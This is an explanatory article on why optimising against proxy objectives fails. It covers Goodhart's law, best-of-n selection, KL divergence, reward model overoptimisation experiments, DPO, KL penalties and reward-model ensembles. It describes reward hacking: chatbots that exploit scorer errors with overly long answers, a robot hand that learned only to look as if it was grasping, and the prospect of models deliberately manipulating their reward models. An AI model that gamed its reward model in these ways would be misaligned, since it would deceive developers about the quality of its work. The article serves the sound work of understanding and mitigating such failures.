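# Why optimising against a proxy objective is hard: evidence from reward models, benchmarks and adversarial search

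## What a proxy objective is and why search favours its errors

A proxy objective is a measurable score that someone optimises in place of the true objective, which is what they actually want. The true objective is usually hard to measure, and sometimes impossible. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the examples of schools that care about education but track test scores, and people who care about health but may end up counting steps. Similarly, a company that builds a chatbot wants helpful and accurate answers, but people cannot read and check millions of them. So OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and uses its predictions as the score. Benchmark scores and software test suites are also proxies.

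A rough proxy can work well as a gauge, but problems start when someone searches for whatever scores highest on it. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that search. Keeping the best of a thousand candidates applies more pressure than keeping the best of ten. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about statistical regularities that collapse when authorities try to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

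The popular wording of Goodhart's law leaves open how bad the results of optimising a proxy can be. A high score may only exaggerate a real improvement. Further search may also become useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of the law, or harmful, which they call the strong form. Overoptimisation is the harmful case, where further raising the proxy score lowers the true objective. A small calculation can produce either mere exaggeration or a collapse in the true objective.

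### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose an employer interviews 1,000 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the applicant's true value, meaning how good they would be at the job, and an error, which may come from luck or nerves. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

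The score is the sum of two independent standard normals, value and error, so it is normal with standard deviation √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal is 3.24 on average, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). The winner's expected score is therefore √2 × 3.24, or about 4.58. Value and error enter the sum in the same way, so each contributes half of that on average, or about 2.29.

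The interview's errors cancel out over all 1,000 applicants. But an applicant needs luck as well as ability to come first, so the top scorer's score includes a large error in their favour. The employer still gets someone with a value of 2.29, far above the average of 0, though the best applicant in the pool has an expected value of 3.24.

When the two variances differ, the expected value of a candidate with proxy score p is

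p × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)).

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. If the error has a quarter of the variance of the value, the factor is 0.8, and the winner scores 3.62, of which 2.90 is real. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the factor is 0.2, and the winner scores 7.25, of which 1.45 is real. The less accurate interview therefore picks a winner with a higher score but less real value.

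Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe the result as disappointment that a decision-maker should expect even when every estimate is unbiased. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for it by multiplying each score by a factor that shrinks it. If every applicant's error has the same variance, the factor is the same for all of them, so the correction does not change whom to hire.

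The formula holds up reasonably well in practice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang then measured how much of the winner's lead over its rivals remained on other questions. A shrinkage factor of the same form predicted this share with an average error of 0.06 across nine settings. When models selected on only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

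### Measuring how hard a search has pushed

Machine-learning researchers call the employer's method best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The number n measures the optimisation pressure. But developers also optimise by training, which changes the model itself and leaves no candidates to count, so they use KL divergence as a measure that covers both methods.

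KL divergence compares a policy before and after optimisation, a policy being the rule or model that chooses the outputs. Take an output y from the optimised policy, work out how many times likelier it has become, take the natural logarithm, and average over the optimised policy's outputs:

KL = average of ln(q(y) / p(y)),

where p is the starting policy's probability and q the optimised policy's. The result is in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimised policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare.

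For best-of-n the answer depends only on n. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. Before selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, which piles up near 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the integral that follows:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

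A rule that always returned something from the top 1/n of outputs would have a KL divergence of ln n nats from the original distribution. Best-of-n has a little less because its winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. This assumes no two outputs tie. With ties, the formula gives an upper bound.

Because of the logarithm, strong optimisation with best-of-n takes a very large number of candidates. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates for every answer, and for stronger optimisation it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nats also measure only how far a policy has moved from its starting point, so a much improved policy and one that produces rubbish can both be at 6 nats.

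### When large errors are common

The employer's result depended heavily on the assumption that luck was normally distributed. Normal distributions have very thin tails, so huge errors almost never happen. Suppose the true values stay the same but the error has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The error's mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, so the correlation between proxy and true value is still 0.71. But an error above 5 now occurs about once in 600 candidates, compared with once in 3.5 million under the normal distribution.

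Suppose the proxy score has density f and cumulative distribution F. Because the true value is a standard normal, the expected true value of the winner is n(n − 1) ∫ f² Fⁿ⁻² over all scores. The last column below gives this expected value, computed numerically.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
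| 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With normal error, the true value of the winning candidate keeps rising slowly as the search continues. With heavy-tailed error, it peaks at about 1.33, with some 40 candidates, and then falls back towards the average of 0. An employer who interviewed a million people with heavy-tailed error would do hardly better than one who hired at random. A small trial would not reveal this decline, since at n = 10 the heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better than the normal one.

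Suppose a candidate has a proxy score of 20. It might have a true value of 0 and an error of 20, or a true value of 1 and an error of 19. A value of 1 is 0.61 times as likely as a value of 0. If errors are normal, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as an error of 20, so the second combination is far more likely, and the most likely split is a value of 10 and an error of 10. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 19 is only 1.23 times as likely as an error of 20, which is too little to make up for the less likely value. A candidate with a very high score is then probably an ordinary one with an enormous error, and the expected true value at a score of 20 is about 0.2.

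El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several pairs of distributions. When the true value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (its tail shrinks like a power of x), the true value of the selected option rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. If the error has a thinner, exponential tail, that value levels off instead. The outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If both follow power laws and the true value has the thicker tail, the proxy works better as the search gets harder. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the heavy-tailed case for training that penalises KL divergence.

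So far the error has been independent of the true value, and under that assumption the winner is never worse than average in expectation. Without independence, the winner's expected true value can fall without limit as selection gets stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, because the worst options have the thickest error tails.

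El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy put ten times too much weight on the user's original taste. Over 100,000 candidate systems, the proxy and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The system with the best proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, when 56,539 was available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right, since they chose the feedback loop to make the point. But it does show that a strong correlation over ordinary candidates can reveal little about the top one.

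### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal, and independent noise is only one of them.

In the regressional variant, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. The job interviews are one example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives another, drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

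The extremal variant occurs when search reaches a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and objective no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who has learned from ordinary days how readings relate to damage will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. This variant is harder to anticipate because the original data may contain no error to notice.

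Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the proxy directly, rather than just use it to choose between options. Grades are correlated with learning, but a teacher who alters the grades in the register breaks that correlation, because the change produces no learning.

In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. The agent can cause any of the other failures on purpose, for instance by steering towards a region where the measure is already wrong. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant say "supposedly" led people to breed cobras for the reward. The story may well be a legend.

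### Why an imperfect proxy need not fail

Some flawed proxies still work however hard they are optimised, and the simplest example is a proxy that is wrong by a constant. If a thermometer reads five degrees too high everywhere, the warmest room still has the highest reading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about best-of-n. A score that equals the true objective plus a constant ranks every output correctly, so drawing more candidates cannot lower the expected true value. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on whether the error is larger for the outputs that the search favours, not simply on how large the error is.

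The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on the starting point and on the limits placed on each feature. Neth works through a model in which the world has two good features, say happiness and beauty, and the true objective is their sum. Resources are limited, so 2^happiness + 2^beauty cannot exceed 20, and neither feature can drop below zero. The proxy counts happiness alone. Maximising it raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, for a total of about 4.25. This is a clear loss if both features start at 3, for a total of 6, but a small gain if both start at 2, for a total of 4. The lower limit on beauty prevents a much larger loss. If beauty could fall to −10, the same search would end at a total of about −5.7.

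*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that every trained model departs somewhat from its developer's intent, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful. It concludes that the harmful regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise it. The two premises are hard to dispute, but they do not establish how the error is distributed. With the normal error in the table above, more search always helps, even though the gap between the proxy and the true objective is substantial. The premises therefore make a stronger case for measuring the true objective as optimisation pressure rises than for expecting collapse by default.

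### Where the errors come from and how a search finds them

The most familiar source of error is a finite sample. A model that would answer half of all possible questions correctly will average 50% on 100-question tests, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score among many models on the same test will therefore be partly luck. Using more questions reduces this error, and testing the selected model on new questions reveals it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, when 16 questions were used for selection, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on a held-out set, which was not used for selection. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

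Another source of error is using a learned model on inputs far from its training data. Maier and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them and fails when the background changes. A reward model can learn a similar shortcut. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model might learn to reward length, because informative answers tend to be long, and so favour longer answers that are no better. Testing such a model on more data like its training data does not help much, because search moves towards outputs that such data does not contain.

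A specification can also leave something out. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its publication count. Even if the count is accurate, it omits originality and significance, so the department publishes many variations on one paper. Collecting more data about publication counts would not fix this omission.

These differences explain why researchers separate overfitting from overoptimisation, which are easily confused because both produce a score that is too good. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that an overfitted model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. In overoptimisation, the model gets better at the proxy, even on new examples, but worse at the true objective. A held-out set therefore detects overfitting, but it misses overoptimisation if the same flawed proxy scores the held-out answers. Detecting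 overoptimisation then requires an independent measurement of what the designer wanted.

The damage an error does also depends on the kind of search. Selection picks among the outputs of a fixed policy, so it can exploit only errors that the policy's outputs already trigger. If one output in a million gets a mistakenly high score, a best-of-1,000 search has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling one. Training is not limited in this way in practice, because it changes the policy. Once an update rewards such an output, the policy produces it more often and later updates reinforce it, so behaviour that began as one output in a million can become common and carry over to new inputs.

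An opponent searches differently again, because it looks for failures directly. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter does not care how the filter performs on typical files. A filter that errs on one file in a million has an excellent average error rate, but an opponent needs to find only one such file and can then reuse it.

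## Reward models for chatbots: true quality rises, then falls

To build a reward model for a chatbot, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which one they prefer. They then train a network to give each answer a single score, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people prefer.

The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

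probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person will choose either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. A network that has learned nothing assigns 50% every time, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere, and they usually set it at the average score of the policy before optimisation.

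The developer then optimises the chatbot against this score, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning typically maximises

average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where λ sets the penalty for moving away. The judges need not be people. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that developers use the same mathematics when another AI model supplies the preferences, and the chatbot may then exploit that model's biases.

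### A large model in place of the human

Finding the point where optimisation stops helping requires measuring true quality many times as the pressure rises, which takes a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true objective by definition. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices but not on the scores behind them. They then optimised a chatbot of 1.2 billion parameters against each of these proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

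The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how much quality the search gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both formulas are empirical, chosen from several that Gao and colleagues tried. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula, however, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats), after being chosen on the basis of results for up to 1,000 (about 6 nats).

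The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured, the peak is at d = 2. The KL divergence there is d² = 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates under the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
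|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten candidates already give 83% of the largest possible gain. The gain peaks at 147 candidates and is only slightly smaller at 1,000. But 60,000 candidates give a smaller gain than five, and more than 24 million would make the chatbot worse than it was without optimisation.

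Whatever the values of α and β, best-of-n search loses all its gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

### What moved the peak

Both coefficients varied smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, however, the same α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore let the search go further before true quality peaked, and the peak was higher.

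More data also improved all the proxies, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they barely beat chance, with a loss of 0.686 against 0.693 for guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depended on the amount of data.

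The size of the chatbot mattered less than expected. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses much sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is thin evidence about much larger models.

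With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the chatbot and to damage it, so a safe number of nats for one method can't be used as a limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

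Independent, normally distributed error would shrink the gain in true quality but not reverse it, as in the job interview example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. They had seen a likely example in other experiments, where chatbots gave very long answers when a short one would have been better.

Their explanation is plausible, but a rise and fall in gold scores does not establish it, because heavy-tailed independent error produces the same shape. Average gold scores below the starting level would be stronger evidence, since independent error cannot produce them.

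One response is to collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if the distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with the same α and β. The total is k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), which simplifies to

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. The formula implies that the score could rise without limit, because each further round could be run to its own peak and add the same gain again. That is implausible, and they expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds.

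### How much safety more labels buy

The missing law for data came in September 2026, from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They start with a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and the true rewards of these answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats. The gain in true reward over a policy that knows nothing about quality is then at most

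σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound is the smaller of two limits. The first comes from the KL divergence. A policy that ignores quality gets a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. A general inequality limits the gain in average reward from moving such a policy by K nats to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This accounts for the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where quality grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

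The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which at most about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about answers outside the comparisons, so picking one of them gives only average quality in expectation. The developer therefore cannot do better than the best of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With σ = 1 and 2pM = 1,000, the limit is 3.72. A thousand times as many comparisons raise it only to 5.26.

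Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to the bound. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a full ranking. It then draws a random group of suitable answers, about e^K of them if there are that many, and returns the highest-ranked one. When K and the data are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. Similar results hold when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and are sometimes wrong.

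In practice, K should grow like ln(pM). Doubling the number of labels then allows for about 0.69 more nats. Best-of-n uses roughly ln n − 1 nats, so this means doubling the number of candidates.

The bound levels off as K grows but does not fall. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given all the labels, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers expected quality. So scarce data can explain why quality stops improving but not, by itself, why it declines. The decline requires a proxy that uses the labels less well than this ideal one, such as a network that extrapolates badly.

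To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion, and a separate chatbot with 4 billion wrote the answers. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy. This peak is the score a developer could get by choosing the best n.

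They fitted the peaks with a + b√(ln M), using ten training-set sizes for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M and 80.3% for one in √M. For the two larger proxies, it explained 98.9% and 97.2%. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning made almost no difference. When they added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the formula explained slightly less of the variation, between 94.7% and 96.3%.

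These results show convincingly that the returns to more labels diminish very fast. The square root is less certain. A line in ln M, without the root, explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than the new law when that proxy had noisy labels. The square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The law also fits even though the gold scores were not normally distributed, as its derivation assumes. The larger training sets contained more prompts, not more comparisons per prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

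The number of comparisons a developer would need to double the peak depends heavily on the fitted law's intercept, a. If a were zero, the peak would be proportional to √(ln M), and doubling it would mean raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 600 comparisons would then need 130 billion. If a were −2b, the same developer would need only about 11,500.

It is safer to compare equal improvements, because the intercept cancels out. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500. To get the same improvement again, the developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times the 300,000 already collected. The next improvement of that size would take even more. Extra labels are worth buying while a dataset is small, but once it is large they are a poor substitute for stopping optimisation before true quality falls.

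### The same decline without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It relies on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/λ).

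Solving this for r gives r = λ ln(new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two scores. The developer can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the formula and train on the recorded choices, with the chatbot in effect serving as its own reward model.

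In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the problem remains even when the chatbot never searches for answers that a separate network overrates. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs, three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

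With a weak penalty, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

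The direct methods go wrong because the preference pairs cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The data contains two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The training loss is lowest whenever these two answers are equally likely, so a policy that puts all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged, achieves the same loss as the sensible policy that gives the first two 50% each. In a small artificial environment, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were missing from the preference data.

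This failure is also hard to spot during training. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model predicted preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so length was not the whole problem.

### When the curve takes another shape

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine when best-of-n produces a peak in true quality in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. As in the KL divergence calculation, let u be an answer's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let r(u) be the true quality at that position. The probability density of the selected answer's position depends only on n, so r(u) determines the whole curve of expected true quality against n.

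Increasing n makes the search less likely to choose answers at positions below e^(−1/n) and more likely to choose those above. At n = 100, the dividing line is at 0.99. As n grows, the result therefore depends on a smaller share of top-scoring answers. If true quality falls as the proxy score rises among those answers, a large enough search will reduce true quality, however good the proxy is elsewhere.

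Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves for true quality, which can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. According to their theorem, the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality, and the slopes of r(u) at the bottom and the top determine which shape occurs.

The theorem is too strong. It implies steady improvement for r(u) = u − 2u² + 1.125u³, which slopes upwards at both ends. But expected quality rises from 0.1146 with one candidate to 0.1167 with two, drops to 0.1069 with seven, and then climbs towards 0.125. A single turn is guaranteed only if r(u) turns at most once. Without that condition, a developer who has measured quality up to some n cannot rule out a later fall or recovery.

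Their experiments do show that a small flaw in the proxy can cause harm. In one, the proxy was exactly right for 95% of answers but ranked the top 5% in reverse order. With about 50 or more candidates, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on up to 80,000 labels from a gold model. With some of these, the gold model's score rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all. Their method for finding the right n requires a sample of true scores, so it reduces the need to measure true quality but does not remove it.

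### The true score is also a model

In all these experiments the "true" score comes from another model, which can also be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among its test questions. With 10 candidate answers, the proxy picked the correct one, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a high proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

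One odd riddle is weak evidence about the averages, but it does show that the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Even human judges would not close the gap entirely. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

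The published curves are probably too optimistic, because the proxies and the gold model in the OpenAI experiment all came from the GPT-3 family and may well share some errors. When a search exploits a shared error, the gold score rises and looks like a real improvement. True quality would then peak before the gold score does.

Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels but left tests with human preferences to future work. Their results do not settle the question, because the label errors were random. Random errors average out as the data grows, but a consistent human bias towards long or flattering answers would not.

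Gao and colleagues warned that the curves may also fail once chatbots are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. They tested chatbots of at most 6 billion parameters in 2022, so their results cannot show where true quality peaks for a model that can work out how its answers will be scored.

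## Penalties, ensembles and pessimism for reward models

A reward model's score can keep rising long after true quality has peaked, so developers need a way to limit the search. They can limit how far the policy moves, score answers more cautiously, or replace the reward model as the policy changes. Each approach assumes something about where the reward model makes errors.

### Early stopping and the KL penalty

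The simplest restraint is to stop training when the quality of the chatbot's answers peaks. A developer saves copies of the chatbot during training, has people or a stronger model judge a sample of answers from each, and keeps the best copy. This requires no theory about the proxy's errors, but it does require trustworthy judgements at many points in training, because the proxy score doesn't show when the peak has passed.

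A KL penalty avoids that measurement by subtracting from the average score λ times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot's outputs similar to the starting policy's, where the reward model is hoped to be accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail to give any protection when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a.

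Suppose that answers from the starting policy score above x with probability 1/x³. A modified policy behaves the same way 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it gives an answer that scores above 1,000. The starting policy gives such answers with a probability of one in a billion. The change raises the average score by about 15, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats, less than that from picking the better of two answers. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million, once in 100,000 times, gets the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes, because almost every answer is one the starting policy would have given.

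With thinner tails, a policy can't raise its average score much while staying close to the original policy. If the original policy's answers score above x with probability e^(−x), raising the average score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats from that policy.

The theorem assumes that the proxy score has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the starting policy, and that true quality has a light tail, but it does not require error and quality to be independent. It proves only that these bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to push up both the score and the KL divergence. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

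To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score random strings, and the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results make the extreme failure unlikely for these two models, but the tests measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

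The assumption that error is independent of true quality is harder to defend than the assumption that it has light tails. Suppose true quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error. As the required score rises, expected quality tends to 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0, but the mediocre answers that pass a high threshold are mostly those with quality close to 1.) They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

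Ordinary errors also matter more as the penalty weakens. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(score/λ), so an error in the score multiplies the answer's weight by e^(error/λ), as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the reward model overrates one answer by a point, that answer becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to correctly scored answers when λ = 1, and about 22,000 times too likely when λ = 0.1. The paper describes the resulting loss of quality as exponential, but only the effect on the weights is strictly exponential. An equal error on every answer cancels out, and if quality is bounded, the loss is too.

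### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If they make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- Mean: the average of the scores
- Worst case: the lowest score
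- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus a × the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The mean rule ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.5, because of the single score of 6. The worst-case rule ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1. The uncertainty-weighted rule with a = 0.5 also ranks the second higher, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its adjusted score to 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

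Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five smaller proxies. They trained all five proxies on the same comparisons, with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

In best-of-n search with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies gave final gold scores about 30% higher than a single proxy did, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule showed some with noisy labels. These percentages probably overstate the benefit of ensembles, because they compare scores at the end of the search, when a single model may be well past its peak. A developer who stopped the search near that peak would gain less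 by switching to an ensemble.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing final quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times larger, which did noticeably reduce final quality.

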